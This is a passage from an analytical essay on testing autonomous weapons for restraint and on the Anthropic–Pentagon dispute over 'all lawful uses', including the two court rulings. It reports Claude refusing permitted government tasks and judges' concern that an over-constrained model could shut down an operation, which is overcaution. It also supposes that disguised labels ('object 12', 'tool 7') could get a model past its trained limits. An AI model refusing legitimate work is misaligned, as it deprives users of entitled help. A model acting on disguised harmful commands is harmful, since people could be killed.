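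The records would be particularly useful for restraint. A log of what a robot saw and why it chose a target could show that it often shot people who had dropped their weapons. The requirement to comply with ROE is less clearly useful. It would make it unlawful to field a weapon that ignores a commander's order to warn before firing, but it would not oblige any commander to give that order. Congress would leave the executive to decide what limits the ROE contain.

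The House passed its own version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while a motion to bring the committee's bill to the Senate floor failed by 50 votes to 46, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group that follows military spending. In mid-September, negotiators from the two chambers were preparing to combine the House bill with the committee's text. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards. Congress does not appear to have passed a final act by early December, so the committee's rules do not yet bind anyone.

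The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation by two thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Under the directive, the services run most of the tests, while this office sets standards, approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the results are good enough. The cut would therefore mainly weaken the independent check on services that want their weapons to pass. The committee's text would give the same office more to do, so Congress could create a legal duty to test with hardly anyone to enforce it. Congress had a similar problem with the Pentagon's civilian harm centre, which it protected by law but could not keep staffed.

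A House Armed Services subcommittee draft addresses testing capacity differently. It would create a register of test sites across the country and allow new regional hubs. More test ranges would help, but the military would still need people with the authority to tell a general that his weapon has failed.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers put a robot through *n* independent trials with surrendering soldiers, and it never fires. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

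(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To show that the robot shoots fewer than one surrendering soldier in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The 95% confidence level means that a robot with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass all 3,000 trials at most one time in twenty.

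A test with a few failures can support the same conclusion if it is longer, provided the testers fix its length in advance.

| Failures | Trials needed to show a rate below *p* | For one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | About 6,300 |

The test can also reject weapons that meet the standard. A robot that fails once in 3,000 trials on average fails a third as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. A maker who wants a 74% chance of passing needs a robot that fails only once in 10,000 trials. This gives suppliers a strong motive to argue for fewer trials or a weaker standard.

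The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" without setting a figure for *p*, and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds. It defines minimizing failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, since otherwise a weapon that never fires would count as the safest. The acceptable level depends on how often soldiers will use the weapon. At one failure in 1,000, a fleet that encounters 50,000 surrendering soldiers would shoot about 50 of them.

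### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Testers might film 30 scenes and replay each one 100 times with small changes. If a scene either always fools the sensor or never does, the testers have only 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and a perfect score shows only that the robot fails in fewer than about one scene in ten.

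It also assumes that the trials resemble the war. If a robot fails once in 1,000 encounters in clear weather but 5% of the time in smoke, and one encounter in ten happens in smoke, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or nearly six in 1,000. Testers who worked only on clear days would have certified a robot that fails nearly six times as often as they thought. This may have happened with the mines in Kuwait, which left far more duds in the desert than the Pentagon's figures predicted.

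Software updates create a different problem because earlier trials tested only the old program. Repeating 3,000 trials after every monthly update would take 36,000 trials a year. The directive instead requires testers to check after a change that critical safety features still work, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. They must also run extra tests if the weapon has a new or altered mode of operation.

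This works well for ordinary code, where engineers can often see which functions a change affects. It is less reliable for a neural network, because retraining the network to recognize a new armoured vehicle may also change how it responds to raised hands. That is a good reason to keep a restraint separate from the part that learns. If a simple timer disconnects the firing circuit for sixty seconds after a warning, the evidence that the timer works still holds after an update to the camera software, as long as nobody changes the connection between the two.

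Enemies are the hardest problem for testing because they can choose the situations a weapon faces. If a robot misjudges one kind of scene that comes up once in 1,000, random testing would put its failure rate at about 0.1%. An enemy who discovers that scene can recreate it every time, raising the failure rate to 100%. He might use it to approach the robot safely, or to make it fire on civilians and discredit the army that sent it. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which in practice means hiring skilled people to try to fool the weapon. If they try for three weeks and fail, that is useful evidence, but there is no formula for converting it into a failure rate.

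DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had met the same problem in an earlier programme called Assured Autonomy. I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, reported that proving autonomous systems safe through physical trials alone would take millions of trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation can reduce that number but gives little confidence about rare disasters. The programme therefore sought to build the case for a system's safety from several kinds of evidence, including proofs like those for Arkin's governor, which cover coded rules but not what the sensors detect. This work has to continue after fielding, and the directive accordingly requires the services to watch for changes that call for more tests.

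### Testing for restraint

All of these methods require an outcome that testers can count. For the legal minimum, testers can set up scenes with wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, and record a violation whenever the weapon wrongly attacks one. But if it kills the unarmed man in the trench, they will record a successful attack under the usual reading of the law. Running more trials doesn't help, because testers don't count a needless but lawful killing as a failure.

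The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", but its definition of that term has the same gap. The term means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Shooting this soldier would therefore not count as unintended if the commander wanted the robot to shoot every enemy soldier in the trench.

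In a hypothetical test, testers put three robots through 900 scenes with actors: 300 with surrendering soldiers, 300 with an unarmed soldier who has not surrendered, and 300 with armed soldiers who attack. One robot follows only the law, one must give every soldier a warning and wait, and one has a fault that stops it from firing at all.

| | Follows only the law | Warns and waits | Never fires |
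|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering soldiers shot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unarmed soldiers shot | 300 | 120 | 0 |
| Attacks stopped | 285 | 240 | 0 |

Counting only legal violations would give all three robots the same perfect score. The second row shows the benefit of the warning, since 180 of the unarmed soldiers surrender during the wait. The third row counts the attacks that get through, which shows the warning's drawback and makes it clear which robot is broken. A commander could use these figures to decide where to require a warning, or whether to limit it to unarmed people.

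Before such a test, someone must write the restraint as a requirement, such as "the robot shall not fire at a person within sixty seconds of warning him". A shot after forty seconds is then a failure, and the testers can apply the 3/*p* rule to this requirement as they would to any other. "Use no more force than necessary" would not work, because two testers watching the same video could disagree about whether the robot had used too much force.

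Testers can establish with great confidence that the robot waits, but they can't establish how many lives the wait will save. Actors know that nobody will shoot them, while real soldiers may freeze, run, or fail to understand the warning's language. The figure of 180 would be a guess about human behaviour until the army had field records. The Senate committee's logs could provide those records if they included who was armed and what happened after each warning. Its repository of failures and near misses probably would not provide them, because lawfully shooting an unarmed man is not a malfunction.

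### ASIMOV

DARPA is trying to measure more than legality through a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme is meant to measure how ethically difficult a planned use of autonomy is and how ready a particular system is to handle it.

Keeping these apart is a good idea. A drone that performs perfectly against a radar on an empty island has passed an easy test, and its score is little help in predicting how it would perform in a village. With a scale of difficulty, a commander could approve the drone for the island and refuse it for the village. The lone soldier would be an interesting case for this scale, because he is an easy case legally but a much harder one morally.

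DARPA's ASIMOV programme asked researchers to break ethical values down into parts, devise ways to evaluate and quantify each one, and build a prototype system to run the evaluations. DARPA announced seven contracts in December 2024, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One went to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), and another went to the company COVAR. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares the intended result to Technology Readiness Levels, the scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature an invention is.

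Peggy Wu, a researcher at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that a machine would have to recognize that it could have done something else before it could assess whether it should have. Wu treats doubt as a matter of probability and warns that the computation "explodes" quickly. A robot with five options at each of ten steps, for instance, has nearly ten million possible sequences to compare. A rule that makes the robot consider only a warning, a retreat or a call to its operator before each shot would need far less computation, and testers could check it.

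DARPA does not appear to have published results by early December 2026, about two years after it announced the contracts. The programme may still produce useful methods, but the choice of values will matter more than the mathematics. Under the Pentagon's five principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A robot could score well on all five and still shoot every unarmed soldier it encountered. A benchmark would give a higher score for sparing them only if its designers counted that as a military value, and Directive 3000.09 does not require the officials who approve weapons to use such a score.

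## Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Directive 3000.09 leaves Pentagon officials to decide which restraints a weapon must have. A supplier can also impose restraints by requiring buyers to agree not to use its product for certain purposes. In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to drop two such restrictions from its military terms. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, excluded the company as a risk to national security. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, which reached opposite results.

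### Two conditions on military use

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of language models that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Its terms became looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

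At first the Pentagon did not treat these conditions as a danger. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

Only the condition on warfare concerns IHL. This condition goes beyond the law, since no rule bans autonomous weapons in general and Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field them after review. But its wording would seem to let an officer use Claude to analyse targets as long as people decide on the attacks, and it doesn't cover robots that run another company's software.

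### The demand and the refusal

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials in a strategy memo to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote in the same memo that "speed wins", and he put the order under a heading that contrasted "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

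On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

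Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying they were "very close".

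### Who decides whether a model is ready

Anthropic's main argument is that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Language models can give unintended answers, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. In a weapon, one such error can kill people. Li and colleagues found that even the best models made legal errors, which gives the argument some support. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how these models behave and fail, not from a wish to second-guess its operations. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

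Reliability can improve, however, and a company that gave only this argument would have to lift its condition once its models tested well enough. Anthropic also called the conditions essential to its purpose and values, a reason that would still apply if the models became more reliable.

The Pentagon's argument begins with accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". There is also a practical argument. If every supplier had its own rules, a commander would have to know whose software was running in each system and what its maker allowed.

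Michael also argued that a supplier's limits could make an operation fail. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time for an exception to one of the conditions, which a ship with a missile seconds away could not do. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

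The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either barred purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who would decide on such uses if the Pentagon's plans changed than about a planned weapon.

The two positions are also closer than they look, because deploying a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may already be unlawful, in which case "all lawful uses" excludes it too. Under the Pentagon's wording, its own testers and lawyers decide whether Claude is reliable enough for a use to be lawful, whereas Anthropic's wording lets the company block a use that those lawyers have approved. A duty to hear the supplier's warning would combine the Pentagon's greater knowledge of the operation with Anthropic's greater knowledge of how the model fails, without giving the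 company a veto. However, officials who believe that speed wins could hear the warning and proceed anyway.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for speech that the First Amendment protects. Anthropic had worked under its own conditions for two years while officials granted it clearances and praised its product. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

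Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before penalizing it, and that the law Hegseth had used did not cover the company. That law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin doubted that officials saw Anthropic as such an adversary, because they had considered compelling it to supply Claude, had kept negotiating with it after the designation, and were by then discussing how to use its newer model, Mythos.

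The ruling did not entitle Anthropic to military contracts, and the company had not asked for that in its appeal in Washington. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation Hegseth made under a later law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (No. 26-1049).

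Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law broadly. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and he held that the person need not intend any harm. Bot Mutiny quotes his statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

On this account, Anthropic trains Claude not to perform some tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas took seriously what he called the "deeply sobering prospect" of an over-constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A commander relying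 on a model has good reason to worry about this, because people could die if the model declined to plan an evacuation because the request mentioned gunfire.

The best-documented refusals are weak evidence about military use because they happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with the result.

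The majority also held that the president and the defence secretary, not judges, must weigh the risks of constrained models against those of unconstrained ones. In its view, Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before making a "clean break". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

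| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Came too late | Soon enough, although it came afterwards |
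| Result | Court sets the designation aside | Designation stands |

The rulings are compatible on the wording of the two laws. The Washington court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive, because the same officials made both designations at the same time. The public record partly supports each account. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, but he also complained that Anthropic would not give the military unrestricted access, which was a complaint about the contract.

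Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. It lists "manipulate" after verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took the word to mean deliberate subversion and deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The change from "adversary" to "any person" supports the majority's view of who can pose a risk, but it does not settle whether an openly stated restriction counts as manipulation. On the majority's reading, a defence secretary could designate almost any developer that trains its model to refuse something.

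On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organizations. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to different threats. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain until a court decides otherwise.

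Both courts based their rulings on procurement law, free speech and fair procedure. Neither had to decide whether an autonomous weapon running on a language model could comply with IHL, or whether Claude is reliable enough for one. A contract that permits "any lawful use" doesn't settle those questions either. It would let the Pentagon apply its own reading of the law, under which the robot may shoot the unarmed soldier in the trench.

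### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

Both sides often conflated limits written into a contract with limits trained into a model.

| | Condition in a contract | Limit trained into a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Anyone with access to the contract | Nobody directly, though testers can infer it from the model's answers |
| Who can change it | Supplier and customer, by agreement | The supplier, by training a new version |
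| How it fails to restrain | A user ignores it and the supplier never finds out | The model does not recognize a barred task |
| How it gets in the way | An officer avoids a use that the contract allows | The model refuses a task that the contract allows |

Anthropic's two conditions were contractual limits. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. If a unit had secretly connected Claude to a gun, the contract would not have stopped the gun, and Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. For the same reason, the contract could not have made a weapon fail in battle.

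Michael's memo described a different danger, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government gave up this claim in San Francisco. A deployed version of Claude does not change, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or disable it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

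Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could still quietly train its moral and policy judgements into the next model, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. The Washington majority accepted a similar point, adding that the Pentagon could not stay with old models "trapped in amber". This is the strongest technical argument against the company. But as Lin pointed out, if the danger exists whatever the contract permits, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing. The Pentagon might answer that the refusal showed how far the company would go for its principles. But that is a judgement about whether to trust the company, and the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

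Testing can reduce the danger but not remove it. The 3/*p* rule applies to wrongful refusals as well as to a weapon's failures, but a clean record gives little protection against a refusal that appears only in a rare situation, such as an order to attack one particular country, because the testers may never try it. The NPR report *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the government's lawyers as calling these models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. An army that wanted to confirm a restraint would face the same difficulty, because it could not inspect the model and find the rule against shooting people who surrender.

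If a contractor broke Anthropic's terms and used Claude to control the robot in the trench, Claude's training might lead it to refuse an order to shoot the unarmed soldier. But if the contractor's software described him as "object 12" and the gun as "tool 7", Claude might issue the command without recognizing what it does. A trained limit depends on what the model can infer about its situation, much as Arkin's governor depends on its sensors. The contract covers the disguised command too, but only a person who knows about the breach can enforce it.

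To make its limits both visible and effective, a supplier could list in the contract the tasks it has trained the model to refuse, and let the customer test for those refusals and any others. The Pentagon would then have less reason to fear hidden limits, though it might still object to the listed ones.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, signed a contract with the Pentagon on the evening of Hegseth's announcement, according to *AI 158 The Department of War*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. Under the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

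This clause requires much less of the Pentagon than Anthropic wanted, though it sounds similar. It applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack. Anthropic's condition would have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons even after senior officials had approved them.

OpenAI also promised technical safeguards. In an internal message obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his judgment is not neutral. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

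Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Those vendors may never have raised them in negotiations, but that does not show what each had agreed to.

### A customer with other suppliers

In his memo, Michael listed restraint beyond the law as a security problem. He wrote that the supply chain risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The Pentagon had worked under the same condition for about a year without complaint. Claude's terms had not become stricter in that time, but the Pentagon's policy had changed, and in 2026 officials objected to a condition they had accepted in 2025.

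Refusing was expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that had nothing to do with weapons. A smaller company might have gone out of business before a court reached a judgment.

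The company still had some bargaining power because its product was good. The Pentagon wanted six months of continued service while it looked for a replacement. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos by about April. A supplier far ahead of its rivals can hold out, but only until they catch up. If five companies sell models of similar quality and four accept any lawful use, the fifth company's refusal keeps its own model out of autonomous weapons but does little to keep such weapons off the battlefield.

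Lin's ruling would let the Pentagon switch suppliers but not punish one for objecting in public. The Washington ruling goes further in the Pentagon's favour. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier in that position could still try to persuade the Pentagon that a limit made its weapons work better, but it would find it much harder to defend a limit meant only to spare people whom the law allows the Pentagon to kill.
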